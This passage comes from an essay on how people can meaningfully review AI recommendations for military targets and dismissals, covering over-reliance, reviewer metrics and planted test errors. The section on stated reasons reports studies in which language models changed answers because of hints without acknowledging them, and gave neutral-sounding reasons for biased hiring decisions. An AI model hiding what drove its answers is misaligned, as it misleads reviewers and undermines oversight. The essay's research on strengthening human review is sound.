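|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| The three most relevant paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| Another AI's explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

The explanation saved time, but people missed more than half of the errors. They trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, but did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the paragraphs or the article. Paragraphs worked well for simple facts, such as a study's location, but people with the full text tended to do better on answers that drew on several parts of an article. An excerpt may therefore be enough to check a building's location, but not to judge a year of someone's work.

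The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and professionals might be more critical. But Irons and colleagues excluded answers from people who had barely opened the supporting information, and an employer cannot exclude managers who never open it.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can also mislead by leaving out what determined the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

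Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 per cent of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress this information, though they may simply leave it out of a short answer. In either case, a reviewer who reads only the final answer will usually miss it.

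The exact rates are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and because hints in multiple-choice questions are artificial. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model that has to calculate a missile's path step by step may therefore explain its answer more reliably than one that adds a one-sentence justification to a score.

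Hiring is an example closer to management. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender. When they added realistic details about the employer, or told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent in favour of Black and female applicants. The instructions warned against bias, and the models' stated reasons sounded neutral.

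Karvonen and Marks found the bias by changing a detail and comparing the results. An employer can do the same. A reviewer should therefore treat a generated explanation as a list of claims to check. The statement "His calls average 11 minutes" may be true even if call length is not the reason for the score.

### Relying on a tool's record

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. If a good understanding of reliability were enough, an officer would not need to know why a model flagged something. People use many instruments, including radars and medical tests, without knowing why they gave a particular result.

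Wood and Rebera defend a cautious version of this view. They think commanders should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves results. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns from subtle cues what the animal is likely to do. An operator who has no idea what mistakes a system makes, or how serious they are, should not use it.

Their strongest argument is that fatigue and overload can exhaust human judgment. A commander facing attacks on several fronts might let an opaque system launch interceptors at incoming missiles so that she can concentrate on decisions that need her. If she refused all such help, she might make worse decisions everywhere.

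Human review can also make a good system worse. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people. If a model has proved more accurate than its reviewers, and the reviewers have no information that the model lacks, their corrections may introduce more errors than they fix.

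However, the model must have a record of accuracy on the kind of case in question. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. The errors could be in 40 of 800 recommendations about missile launchers (5 per cent) and 60 of 200 about buildings (30 per cent). An officer who knew only that the system was 90 per cent accurate would trust it far too much on buildings.

Some decisions also destroy the evidence needed to measure reliability. An army that kills a man because a model marked him as a militant may never find out whether he was one, and a fired agent cannot show that his work would have improved. An employer could keep a random tenth of the workers its software flags and have someone who hasn't seen their scores assess their later work. An army would have to check a sample of names against independent intelligence before attacking, and would still need to check each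 remaining name where feasible.

A reviewer can rely on a system's track record instead of an explanation when testers can find out the right answers, the cases resemble those in the tests, and there is no better evidence about the individual case. Missile defence can meet these conditions, but a list of suspected militants or underperforming workers usually fails at least one.

### A review procedure

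If reviewers can check the individual recommendation, they could follow seven steps. The table shows how these steps apply to a building on a target list and to the San Diego agent whose calls averaged 11 minutes.

| Step | Target | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge independently first | An analyst describes the building from a current image before seeing its label | A team leader assesses the agent's calls before seeing his score |
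| Examine the source data and its age | Origin of the label and date of the last confirmation | Recordings, phone log and the period they cover |
| Search for contrary evidence | Signs of civilian use, public maps, websites | The agent's explanation, transferred calls, technical faults |
| Set the time by the stakes | More for buildings where civilians may be present | More for a dismissal than for a warning |
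| Allow refusal without penalty | The analyst can hold a target until someone resolves her doubts | The team leader can reject the recommendation without harming his own rating |
| Write down a reason | Evidence that the building is military now | Evidence of poor work apart from the score |
| Keep a log | Data, model version, checks and approvals | The same, kept until the time for an appeal has passed |

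One way to interrupt reviewers before they can accept an AI recommendation is to withhold it until they have made their own judgment. *VArify* (2026) also lists delays and prompts to consider risks or alternatives. These measures do not always improve judgment. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they led people to accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer correct ones, and people did best under the conditions they liked least. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) likewise cites evidence that such measures reduce over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance.

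The team leader's first judgment is not fully independent if he knows the software flagged everyone whose file he receives. The call centre could mix in files of agents the software had not flagged. Adding an equal number would double the reading from 80 to 160 hours a year, but it would also show whether he can tell good work from bad without the score. An army could similarly mix known civilian buildings into an analyst's images, though this would take some of her time.

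**Source data and its age.** The experiment by Irons and colleagues gives the best support for this step, since people caught about twice as many errors when shown the relevant paragraphs as when shown an explanation. The evidence should be on the screen rather than behind a link, because participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* opened a link only about a quarter of the time. A polished display can't replace the evidence. *VArify* cites a study in which even experts overtrusted wrong outputs that came with a helpful-looking chart.

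If the database records when someone last confirmed an entry, showing that date takes almost no effort. At Minab, however, the analyst's note about the school never reached the target database. A new satellite image requires more resources and may take time to arrive. Call recordings are easy to play, but keeping them creates a privacy risk for customers and staff.

**Contrary evidence.** Asking reviewers to consider the other side has had mixed results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, some participants saw arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the model's confidence was low. They followed the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Facts from outside the model may be more useful. *Justified or Just Convincing?* concludes that justifications need such information to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

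For a dismissal, the easiest way to get new facts is probably a half-hour conversation with the agent. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks proposes using AI to challenge each recommended target continuously on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Software could compare thousands of entries with public maps faster than any analyst. But a second model that reads the same outdated database will repeat the database's errors, and the article acknowledges that questioning a system can use up the time the system saves.

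The time allowed for a review should depend on the stakes. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

A targeting team with 100 hours to review 1,000 targets could do something similar. It could spend two minutes on each of 900 launchers visible in current images and 42 minutes on each of 100 buildings, instead of six minutes on every target. The team must not sort targets by label alone, because a school labelled as a naval base would look like a routine military target. Any building with an old entry should get the longer check.

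In the call centre, suppose a tenth of the flagged agents do not deserve dismissal, and a two-hour review catches 80 per cent of those mistakes. The employer then spends 25 hours of staff time for each wrongful dismissal it prevents. If only 1 per cent of the flags were wrong, it would spend 250 hours. An employer may find that too expensive, but the agent would lose his job because of the mistake, so the decision to review flags should not depend on the employer's costs alone.

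**Refusal without penalty.** The evidence for this step is indirect. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, a reviewer who must write a report only when she disagrees has an extra reason to agree. Requiring the same report for approval and refusal would remove that reason. Refusals can still have bad consequences, because a launcher may move while an analyst waits for a new image, and the call centre may keep paying someone who does bad work. A second person can reconsider a refusal, as long as the first reviewer is not penalised for it.

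A substantive review would require a written reason for the decision and a log. After the American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. War on the Rocks warns that armies cannot learn from mistakes this way if nobody can follow how a system chose a target. The log should contain the input data, the model version, the output, the reviewer's first judgment and the evidence she opened. Testers could then change an input and run the same model again, which would reveal more about what caused an error than the model's own explanation would.

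Writing a reason takes a few minutes, so reviewers may paste in a standard sentence or let a chatbot write it. The form should therefore include a field for a specific piece of evidence, such as a recording or a dated image. In California, this evidence would also help an employer prove that someone had corroborated the software's output. The logs also need protection, because an army's logs would reveal its sources to an enemy and a company's would contain personal data.

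### Measuring what reviewers catch

An organisation can follow all seven steps on paper and still approve most of the wrong recommendations. To find out whether this is happening, it has to compare reviewers' decisions with the right answers. The table shows three ways of reviewing 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Override rate | Share of approvals that are wrong | Sensitivity (d′) |
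|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reviewer | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 7.5% | 7.6% | 1.1 |
| Random rejection | 7.5 on average | 67.5 on average | 7.5% | 10% | 0 |
| Strong reviewer | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 12.5% | 2.3% | 2.5 |

The weak reviewer has the same override rate as someone who rejects recommendations at random. Her review has some value because it reduces the share of approved recommendations that are wrong from 10 to 7.6 per cent, but the override rate does not reflect this. The rate also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and she reviewed them exactly as before, her override rate would fall to 5.5 per cent.

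The last column comes from signal detection theory, a method for separating the ability to tell two things apart from the general willingness to say yes or no. It uses the detection rate and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that a reviewer rejects:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes about −1.64. For the weak reviewer, z(30%) is −0.52, and −0.52 minus −1.64 gives a d′ of about 1.1. For the strong reviewer, z(80%) is 0.84, which gives about 2.5. A reviewer who rejects at random rejects wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, so their d′ is 0. The formula assumes that reviewers' impressions of right and wrong cases follow bell curves of equal width, which is only approximately true.

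A reviewer can catch more errors without becoming better at recognising them. If the weak reviewer became more suspicious but kept a d′ of 1.1, she might reject 61 wrong recommendations and 180 correct ones. The share of her approvals that were wrong would fall to about 5 per cent, but she would reject 135 more correct recommendations than before. That could be a good trade for strikes on buildings, where a delay is less serious than killing a family, but it would be a bad one for missile defence.

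Applying the same calculation to the estimated rates in the experiment by Irons and colleagues gives a d′ of about 2.0 for people with the full article, 1.9 for those with paragraphs and 1.8 for those with an explanation. The explanation therefore seems to have made people much more willing to accept answers, but only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. These figures are rough and based on group averages, but they suggest that an employer might improve reviews partly by asking reviewers to reject doubtful cases, as well as by giving them better evidence.

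### Planting errors

In real work, nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and recording whether the screener notices. An army could test reviewers the same way by adding a school with an outdated military label to a target list, and an employer could add the record of an invented agent whose long calls have an innocent explanation. The software would have to withdraw each planted case before an order or a letter went out.

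If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 67 to 89 per cent. Testers would need roughly 250 planted errors to narrow the interval to about 5 points on either side. They would also need to include recommendations known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

Planted errors must resemble real ones. Irons and colleagues edited their wrong answers to match the format and level of detail of the correct ones, so that participants could not recognise them by superficial cues. But testers can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and a reviewer may learn to spot typical test cases while missing a new kind of error. Some tests should also cover errors of omission.

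Frequent test cases may also make reviewers more alert than usual. But if only one case in a hundred is a planted error, testing reviewers on 50 planted errors requires 5,000 reviews. The San Diego call centre, which flags 40 agents a year, would need 125 years. Small employers would have to use a separate set of old cases or pool their results with other customers of the same vendor. A separate test is less realistic because the reviewers know nobody will lose a job.

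Organisations can also investigate a random sample of approved cases. Among 200 approvals, the weak reviewer would miss about 15 mistakes and the strong one about five. This measures real errors, but each investigation has to be much more thorough than the original review, and for a strike it should happen before the attack.

### Outputs that no feasible review could check

Both methods require someone to establish the right answer. If no one can, even with plenty of time, a test cannot show that the review works. This could happen if the software predicts that an agent will perform badly next year, or labels a man a member of an armed group when the only evidence is whom he phones.

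An organisation should not base an irreversible decision on an output that its staff cannot check and whose reliability for that kind of case is unknown. For example, a military should not put someone on a list for attack just because a score suggests that they belong to an armed group.

The same score could have a less dangerous use. Intelligence officers could use it to decide where to look for further evidence, and a manager could offer training to an agent predicted to struggle. These uses can still do harm, for example by subjecting innocent people to more surveillance, but someone can stop the surveillance or withdraw the training if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

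Defenders of such systems can argue that human judgement is also fallible. Analysts have hunches they cannot explain, supervisors hold grudges, and an army that gives up a scoring system may miss fighters who later kill people. These risks are a good reason to test human nominations in the same way, with planted errors and independent checks. If people prove less accurate than the software, the organisation needs better evidence for both, because a hunch that nobody can check does not justify killing or dismissing someone any more than an unexplained score does.
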